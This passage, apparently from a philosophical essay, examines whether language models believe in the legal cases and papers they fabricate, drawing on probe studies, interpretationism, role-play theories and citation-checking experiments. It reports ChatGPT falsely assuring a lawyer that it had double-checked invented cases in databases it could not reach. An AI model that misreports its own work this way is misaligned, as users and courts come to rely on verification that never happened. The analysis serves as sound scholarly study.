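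Any probe for truth faces this difficulty. In most collections of test sentences, the true ones also contain more familiar combinations of names and facts, so a probe could do well by measuring familiarity. Only cases where familiarity, existence and truth come apart can show what it measures:

| Sentence | Is the name of the source familiar? | Does the source exist? | Is the sentence true? |
|---|---|---|---|
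| A correct description of a paper published after training | No | Yes | Yes |
| "Karpathy wrote the ImageNet paper" | Yes | Yes | No |
| "Van der Geer wrote 'The art of writing a scientific article'" | Probably | No | No |
| "*Varghese* does not exist" | Probably, after the news reports | No | Yes |
| "*Bourguignon* held that H", printed in 2023 | Presumably not | No | Disputed |

The article by Van der Geer is the nonexistent one cited in Elsevier's template. Based on Niimi's findings, a model trained on the many papers that list it might reproduce the reference almost perfectly. The model would probably name the same authors every time, and several models might agree. The reference could then pass both Agrawal and colleagues' indirect test and Naser's test of agreement, because both depend on how often people have repeated a reference.

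The last row raises a labeling problem. Someone training a truth probe has to decide whether to label "*Bourguignon* held that H" false or leave it out as neither true nor false, and theories of empty names disagree about that. If many of the false sentences are about invented sources, the probe may learn to classify sentences with unfamiliar names as false. A signal attached to a name does not have to represent any sentence as true or false, so these findings are compatible with Mácha's claim that models lack separate representations of propositions. Whether such a signal could be part of a belief is a separate question.

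These experiments also differ from Lee's exchange with ChatGPT in when the unfamiliar name appeared. Researchers who examined models' internal features put the name in the question. Lee asked for authority on a rule, so ChatGPT had no invented name to register as unfamiliar until it had begun to print one. Agrawal and colleagues avoided this problem by giving the finished title back to the model, and a model that drafts its answer before showing it to the user could do the same. Such a check might have rejected *Bourguignon*, but it might also have rejected *Kay v. Desantis*, the real decision at the same citation, because few people had ever written about it.

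## How a text generator differs from a mistaken believer

When Lee filed her brief, she presumably believed that a New York court had decided *Bourguignon*. She was mistaken in an ordinary way, as Le Verrier was about Vulcan. ChatGPT had given her the name of the decision. If it also believed the decision existed, it made the same mistake. If it had no belief about the matter, only Lee was mistaken.

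### Signs of belief

Someone in Lee's position would show the belief in several ways:

- She would name the same case on Monday and on Thursday.
- She would draw conclusions from it, for example that a judge wrote the opinion and that her opponent could read it.
- She would act on it, as Lee did when she cited the decision to a federal court.
- She would give it up, or at least start to doubt it, when nobody could find the decision.
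- She could explain how she came to believe it, in Lee's case by asking ChatGPT.

People can lack any one of these and still believe something. For example, they may forget where they learned it, or keep believing it after others have refuted it. But it would be odd to say that someone believed in *Bourguignon* if all five were missing.

Steady answers alone don't show a steady commitment, because people sometimes say things they don't believe. An actor playing Aristotle can say that the Sun goes around the Earth while believing the opposite. Sturgeon, Africa and Black (2026), in *When Role-playing, Do Models Believe What They Say?*, looked for a similar gap between what language models say and what they believe. They had models play characters whose beliefs differ from the modern consensus, and used probes to check whether the models' internal representation of truth changed along with their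 statements. That representation changed little when the researchers created the character with a prompt, worked examples or ordinary fine-tuning. It changed a lot under emergent misalignment, in which training on a narrow kind of bad behavior makes a model behave badly in general. A method called Open Character Training had a smaller effect.

Something in a model can therefore stay the same while its statements change, at least for facts like the Earth's orbit, which the training text repeats many times. That doesn't show that a model has anything equally stable for a decision nobody had written about.

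The evidence on inference is mixed, and much of it is old. Cappelen and Dever, adapting an example from Douglas Hofstadter, asked ChatGPT 3.5 for the world record for crossing the English Channel on foot. It answered that Dave Yeates had walked across at low tide in 1975, in about five hours. They then asked whether crossing the Channel on foot was possible, and it said no. They also discuss an experiment by Berglund and colleagues, in which GPT-4 correctly answered 79% of questions like "Who is Tom Cruise's mother?" but only 33% of reversed questions like "Who is Mary Lee Pfeiffer's son?"

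Newer models reason much better, but this may not remove one difference between them and Lee. Once "*Bourguignon*" is in a conversation, a model can draw conclusions about the case because the name is part of its input, as it could with a case the user had just made up. Lee's conclusions didn't depend on having the name in front of her.

A chatbot that only prints text can do little that would count as acting on a belief, but one with tools can check its own sources. Rao, Wong and Callison-Burch (2026), in *Detecting and Correcting Reference Hallucinations in Commercial LLMs and Deep Research Agents*, asked models 435 questions and gave them a program that checks whether a web link works and, if it doesn't, whether the Wayback Machine, an archive of web pages, ever saved a copy. GPT-5.1, Claude Sonnet 4.5 and Gemini 2.5 Pro removed or replaced nearly all their broken links. In a preliminary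 test, the smaller GPT-5-nano used the program but kept proposing links the program had flagged, and 48 apparently invented links remained through as many as 14 rounds of correction.

The larger models responded roughly as a person does on learning that a source is missing, but the correction may not last. Herrmann and Levinstein (2024) point out in *Standards for Belief Representations in LLMs* that a standard model keeps nothing in its weights from one conversation to the next. Unless the surrounding software saves a note, the same model can print the same dead link tomorrow. This makes models unlike most people, but it doesn't prove that they have no beliefs, since a person with severe amnesia also loses every correction and nobody concludes that they believe nothing.

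The sign that seems most clearly missing from ChatGPT's answer is a history of being misled. Lee's mistake came from ChatGPT, but as far as anyone knows, ChatGPT did not get *Bourguignon* from any text. The name probably came from a pattern of case titles and a random draw. By contrast, a model that cites the phantom article from Elsevier's template has picked it up from the many papers that list it, much as a trusting student might.

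A chatbot's statements about its own sources are a poor guide to where those sources came from. Magnus (2025), in *On trusting chatbots*, notes that ChatGPT's false assurance in *Mata v. Avianca* included a claim that it had double-checked the cases in legal databases, which it could not consult. People also give false accounts of how they formed their beliefs, so the false reply doesn't settle whether ChatGPT had a belief.

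### Belief as the best explanation of behavior

Whether such signs amount to belief depends on what belief is. According to interpretationism, the test is whether treating a system as a rational agent with beliefs, desires and intentions gives a good explanation of its behavior. A good explanation is simple and predicts what the system would do in many other circumstances. Lederman and Mahowald compare a falling apple with someone buying coffee. Saying that the apple wants to reach the ground is no simpler than citing gravity and predicts less. But saying that the customer wants coffee and believes she can buy it there is far simpler than describing her cells, and predicts her behavior about as well.

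Lederman and Mahowald use interpretationism to argue that invented names are evidence that models have attitudes. If GPT-4 intended "Marion Starlight" to stand for Robespierre, that would explain the facts it listed and predict its answers to further questions about Starlight. Without assuming that interpretationism is true, they argue that anyone who gives it some chance of being true should become more confident that models have beliefs and intentions.

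Suppose, for example, that someone thinks interpretationism has a 40% chance of being right. If it is right, the naming game raises the probability that models have attitudes from 30% to 50%. If it is wrong, the game changes nothing. Overall confidence then rises by

0.4 × (0.5 − 0.3) = 0.08

or eight percentage points. The argument is sound as far as it goes, but the size of the increase depends on how much better the explanation in terms of intentions really is. Lederman and Mahowald acknowledge that some philosophers would explain the same behavior by internal representations that fall short of belief.

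Even if the argument succeeds, it doesn't show that ChatGPT believed *Bourguignon* existed. An interpretationist could explain its answer in at least two ways. Perhaps ChatGPT did believe this and wanted to tell Lee about the decision. Or perhaps it wanted to give her a case, had no particular one in mind, and believed only that New York decisions have titles of this sort. Both explanations attribute beliefs and desires to ChatGPT, but they lead to different predictions about the next lawyer who asks the same question. That lawyer should also hear about *Bourguignon* if the first explanation is right, but will probably get a different case if the second is.

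A model could have many beliefs without believing what it writes about an invented source, just as a student who guesses on an exam may not believe the guess.

### Looking for beliefs inside the model

Herrmann and Levinstein doubt that behavior alone will reveal a model's beliefs. One can find out which of two things a person thinks more likely by offering a choice of bets, but a model can't collect its winnings and may not want them. On the other hand, researchers can read and alter a model's internal states far more easily than a person's. Herrmann and Levinstein therefore look for an internal representation that marks sentences as true or false, or as more or less probable, and that helps determine the output. They propose four conditions, each of which a representation can meet to a greater or lesser degree:

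| Condition | What it requires | Difficulty |
|---|---|---|
| Accuracy | The marks are mostly right on subjects where the model should be right | In any usable test, other properties coincide with truth, such as being easy to verify online |
| Coherence | A sentence and its negation get opposite marks, and rewordings get the same one | "Most Westerners believe this" can pass the same test |
| Uniformity | The same representation works across different subjects | Researchers have found different directions for truth even in positive and negative statements about cities |
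| Use | The model relies on the marks as one would rely on beliefs | Nobody understands a model's whole procedure well enough to test this in general |

Herrmann and Levinstein's experiments show that a probe can accurately separate true from false statements in one set without detecting truth in general. Azaria and Mitchell had trained probes on simple statements without negations, and the probes separated true from false very well. When Herrmann and Levinstein added sentences such as "Paris is not the capital of France", accuracy on a set of common facts fell from over 80% to between 40% and 60%.

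Researchers can test whether a model uses a representation by changing the representation and checking whether the model's output changes. In an example from Herrmann and Levinstein, someone leaving the house in the rain can take an umbrella, a newspaper or an apple. If changing the representation to mark "umbrellas help keep people dry" as false makes the model recommend the newspaper, the representation was probably functioning as a belief.

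These conditions allow for mistakes, since accuracy applies to the representation as a whole and not to every sentence. But ChatGPT was wrong in the way Lee was only if the claim that the Third Department decided *Bourguignon* had the same kind of mark as "Paris is in France", and that mark helped produce the answer. A mark that appeared only after ChatGPT had printed the name could have affected what came next, but it couldn't explain why the name was there. Nobody examined ChatGPT's internal states at the time, so we don't know whether these requirements were met.

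The features that distinguish known names from unknown ones partly meet the condition of use, because altering them changes whether a model answers. They don't meet the condition of coherence, because they apply to names, which can't be negated the way statements can.

Herrmann and Levinstein leave open whether beliefs must be stable over time. They think philosophers agree less about such requirements and the tools for testing them are immature. A model might therefore meet their four conditions for a belief about *Bourguignon* during one answer and about a different case in the next. It would be strange to call this the kind of belief Lee had, which lasted at least long enough for her to write and file a brief.

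Some views require more for belief than a good explanation or the right internal states. Magnus argues that a chatbot has no beliefs in the usual sense because it has only a model of discourse, with no independent connection to the world the discourse is about. Researchers trained a small language model on records of the board game Othello and found that it had developed an internal representation of the board. Magnus accepts this result but points out that the model was trained only on games. He argues that in a general chatbot, a representation of the board would compete with everything else people have written, including essays on Shakespeare's *Othello*.

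That is a good reason to expect errors, but not to rule out belief. In response to similar arguments, Herrmann and Levinstein say that a system can track the truth even if it developed for some other purpose. Evolution favored people who had surviving offspring, and they came to have many true beliefs as a by-product. Lawyers also learn most of what they know about New York decisions by reading.

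Other critics require a body, a capacity for pleasure or the ability to justify one's claims for belief. On such a view, a model that lacked the required feature didn't believe in *Bourguignon*, whatever its answers or internal states.

### Actors, libraries and agents

Shanahan, McDonell and Reynolds (2023), in *Role-Play with Large Language Models*, suggest describing a chatbot as playing a character. People can then use everyday words such as "believes" about the character without attributing to the model human characteristics it lacks. Shanahan's later essay, *Still "Talking About Large Language Models"* (2024), describes this as a way to use such language "with a degree of impunity". On this account, ChatGPT played a helpful legal assistant, and that character told Lee about *Bourguignon*. The account also explains the false assurance in *Mata*, since a conscientious assistant would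 say that it had double-checked. On Mallory's view, by contrast, the users are the ones pretending.

Cappelen and Dever object that role-playing takes more psychology than answering a question. Someone playing a person who answers a question needs a plan to play the part and beliefs about how to do it well. So if the role-play account was meant to avoid attributing a mind to the model, it attributes a more complicated one instead. Shanahan and colleagues can answer that "role play" describes the pattern of the output and doesn't imply that anyone planned a performance, but then the term doesn't explain why the output has that pattern.

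The findings of Sturgeon and colleagues fit the idea of role play well, because a model playing Aristotle can make his statements while its representation of truth barely changes. But they also suggest that there is more to the model than the characters it plays. If its representation of the Earth's orbit stays the same in every role, that representation is a candidate for the model's own belief. An invented decision may be different, because a character might assert that *Bourguignon* exists when nothing in the model represents the decision as either real or unreal.

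The psychologist Alison Gopnik and her colleagues compare models to libraries and printing presses, which they call cultural technologies because they pass on what people have written without being agents. A library can contain a false book without believing it, so this view easily explains how a model can repeat the phantom article. *Bourguignon* is harder to explain because no one had written about it, and libraries don't normally produce catalog cards for books that nobody wrote. Lederman and Mahowald remove part of this difficulty by showing how a system without beliefs could recombine text into new sentences. But if a cultural technology can produce new falsehoods, people can't trust it as they would trust a library to hold the books in its catalog. Magnus similarly objects that calling chatbots a way of passing on information takes for granted that their output could be worth believing.

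Cappelen and Dever defend the opposite view. In a passage that Stone and Stojnić quote, they call ChatGPT "a full-blown linguistic and cognitive agent—on par with humans". They don't think hallucinations count against this, because people also contradict themselves, make things up and hold absurd beliefs. They consider three ways in which a model's errors might still be worse:

- A critic may say that models make too many errors. Cappelen and Dever reply that the number depends on the tasks, and that an eight-year-old would also fail many of them without anyone doubting that the child has a mind.
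- A critic may say that the errors are too wild, as with the walk across the Channel. They reply that a strange answer is less troubling once it has an explanation. The question assumed that someone had made the crossing, and ChatGPT may have a strong compulsion to do what people ask.
- A critic may say that models fail at easy tasks. They reply that what is easy or normal for a model may depend on its training, as human vision depends on the conditions in which it evolved.

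They also deny that explaining a model's statements by text prediction rules out explaining them by beliefs. They imagine someone who proves theorems by watching the audience's faces and adjusting each step until people approve. Despite his unusual method, at some point he would be a mathematician.

These replies make it hard to argue from fabricated sources that models have no minds, but they don't show that a fabricated source expresses a belief. If Lee asked for authority on a point that no New York court had decided, the explanation of the Channel answer fits her case well, since ChatGPT would have been under pressure to supply something that didn't exist. But people who feel compelled to answer often say things they don't believe. An eight-year-old who makes up a story has a mind, and may know that the story is made up.

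Cappelen and Dever also argue that ChatGPT aims at truth. Training keeps the weights that score well, much as evolution keeps traits that help an organism reproduce, and the text used as the standard comes largely from people who were trying to say true things. But pretraining rewards prediction, and a popular myth is as easy to predict as an equally common fact. The philosopher Emma Borg, whom they discuss, concludes that the standard for model output is plausibility rather than truth, so the output can be meaningful without being assertion. They again cite human irrationality in reply, but Borg's objection concerns what the output is supposed to achieve, not how often it fails.

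In *The Philosophy of Language Models*, Millière and Buckner (2026) trace such disputes to deep disagreements about the nature of language and cognition. More examples of hallucination are unlikely to settle these disagreements, but such examples can still help decide whether a model was committed to a particular invented source.

### Asking the same question ten times

Suppose ten people each open a new conversation with the same model and ask, "Which court decided *Matter of Bourguignon*, in what year, and what did it hold?" The conversations have to be separate because, within one conversation, the model's earlier answers are part of its input and it can copy them.

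| The ten answers | What they would show | What they would leave open |
|---|---|---|
| All give the Third Department, 2014 and H | The model strongly associates these details with the name | Whether it represents the claim as true |
| All describe a decision, but the courts, years and holdings differ | The model readily continues as if the case existed, without settled details | Whether it is committed to there being such a case |
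| Some describe a decision and others say there is none | Small random differences can change whether it accepts the name | Whether it has some intermediate degree of confidence |

If the model gives a particular answer with probability p in each conversation, the chance of getting it ten times in a row is p¹⁰. For p = 0.5 that is about 0.001, and for p = 0.74 it is about 0.05. Ten matching answers are therefore good evidence that the model strongly favors one answer, provided each was an ordinary random draw.

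That proviso matters because developers can adjust the temperature, a setting that controls how random the sampling is. At the lowest temperature, the model always picks the most probable next token. Suppose it gives 2014 a probability of 12% as the year and every other year less. It will then print 2014 all ten times, although it gives the other years a combined probability of 88%. The consistency of those answers would not show that the model is firmly committed to 2014.

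Even at an ordinary temperature, a model can give stable answers without believing them, just as a printed encyclopedia gives every reader the same answer. An invented title may resemble a famous one so closely that the model always names the famous paper's authors, as GPT-4 did in the consistency tests. The question may also contain the answer. If the ten people had included "3d Dep't 2014" in their questions, the model would only have had to repeat it.

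Unstable answers are also hard to interpret. A scholar who is sure that a paper exists but has forgotten the year may guess 2012 one day and 2015 another. If a model's ten answers agree on the author and subject but give different years, they look more like this scholar's guesses than like pure invention. If the subject, court and parties all changed as well, the only mistaken belief the ten answers could share would be that something called *Bourguignon* exists.

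Varied answers might also reflect degrees of belief. If three of the ten give 2014, perhaps the model has about 30% confidence in that year and its answers are random draws from its probabilities. It would then lack a firm belief in 2014 but could still have a weaker one. However, people who are 30% sure usually say they are guessing. A model that states incompatible dates as fact in different answers is at least not reporting its confidence as a careful person would.

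Shanahan and colleagues use the game of twenty questions to illustrate what may be happening. A person playing the game thinks of an object and answers questions about it. A chatbot can answer consistently without having settled on an object, and produce a fitting one only when the player gives up. Rerunning the end of the game may produce a different object. Similarly, a model's answers about *Bourguignon* could be consistent within each conversation, because each new detail has to fit the earlier ones, yet differ between conversations.

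Asking ten times for New York authority on the minimum wage, without mentioning *Bourguignon*, would reveal more. A model committed to the decision should cite it in most conversations. Researchers could then tell the model that nobody can find the case and see whether it withdraws related claims, such as who won. They could also check whether an internal representation of truth changes at the same time. No single result would prove that the model believed in the case, but a model that passed all these tests would be much more like Lee than one that only gave the same answer ten times.

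### What changes when a model looks up its sources

The essayist anotherpanacea describes what a model without tools is missing using the philosopher Wilfrid Sellars's idea of picturing. Sellars held that language needs more than logical connections between sentences. Sentences, as objects in the world, must also form patterns that match how things are, which they do because observation and inquiry keep correcting them. A model without tools inherits the results of other people's observations, but has no independent way to get from a sentence it is about to print to the thing the sentence describes. With a case database, it becomes part of a larger system in which the fact that a decision doesn't exist can change the output.

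If the Third Department issues a decision tomorrow, a model answering from its weights could print the decision's name only by luck, whereas a model with search could find it. If a search for *Bourguignon* returns nothing, the model's input includes evidence against citing it. anotherpanacea expects that the tools he has now would catch such a mistake.

But a search tool corrects a citation only if the model uses the results, and it often doesn't. Rao and colleagues checked the links in answers from ten systems with search. Between 3.0% and 13.3% of the links didn't work and had no record in the Wayback Machine, so the researchers classed them as hallucinated. Two "deep research" agents, which run many searches and write long reports, had a rate of 10.7%, compared with 4.8% for the other eight systems. More searching evidently doesn't guarantee better citations. These systems date from 2025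 or earlier, so current ones may do better.

Some of these links may have pointed to real pages that the archive never saved, which would make the rates too high. A model can also invent a link for a real article, so an invented link doesn't prove that the source is invented. Even when a link works, the page may not support the claim.

For the two Claude models and OpenAI's deep research agent, more than half of the broken links had an archived copy, which suggests that the links had once worked and that the models got them from an out-of-date search index. For four other OpenAI models, none of the broken links had an archived copy. There were only about 110 of these links, but Rao and colleagues think the models may have generated the addresses rather than taken them from search results.

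Two other works support this caution. *GhostCite* (2026) tested 13 models and found that between 14% and 95% of their citations were invalid, and that online search had no consistent effect. *Unmediated AI-Assisted Scholarly Citations* (2026) warns that a model connected to a database may still invent or garble details while processing what the database returns. Ordinary software can avoid this by copying the record into the answer, so that the model chooses a source but never generates the citation.

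Checking afterward seems to work better than searching beforehand. With the link-testing program, the share of broken links fell from 16.0% to 0.6% for GPT-5.1, from 6.1% to 0.1% for Gemini 2.5 Pro and from 4.9% to 0.8% for Claude Sonnet 4.5. The paper elsewhere gives GPT-5.1's final rate of hallucinated links as 1.8%, which doesn't match the 0.6% above, and the program could not classify 10% to 20% of links. The improvement is still large, but GPT-5-nano's failure shows that it depends on the model responding to the program's results. People can fail in the same way, as Lee did when she cited *Bourguignon* although her own search had found nothing.

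None of this requires a model to have beliefs. Magnus doesn't suppose that an online shop's website believes anything, but he trusts it when it lists a product as out of stock, because the listing normally depends on what is in the warehouse. A citation that depends on a court's records deserves trust for the same reason.

Search makes some of a model's errors more like a believer's. When ChatGPT accepted Tay's ghost reference because a web page cited it, the error came from outside the model, and evidence about the page could correct it. A person who read the same page could easily have made the same mistake.
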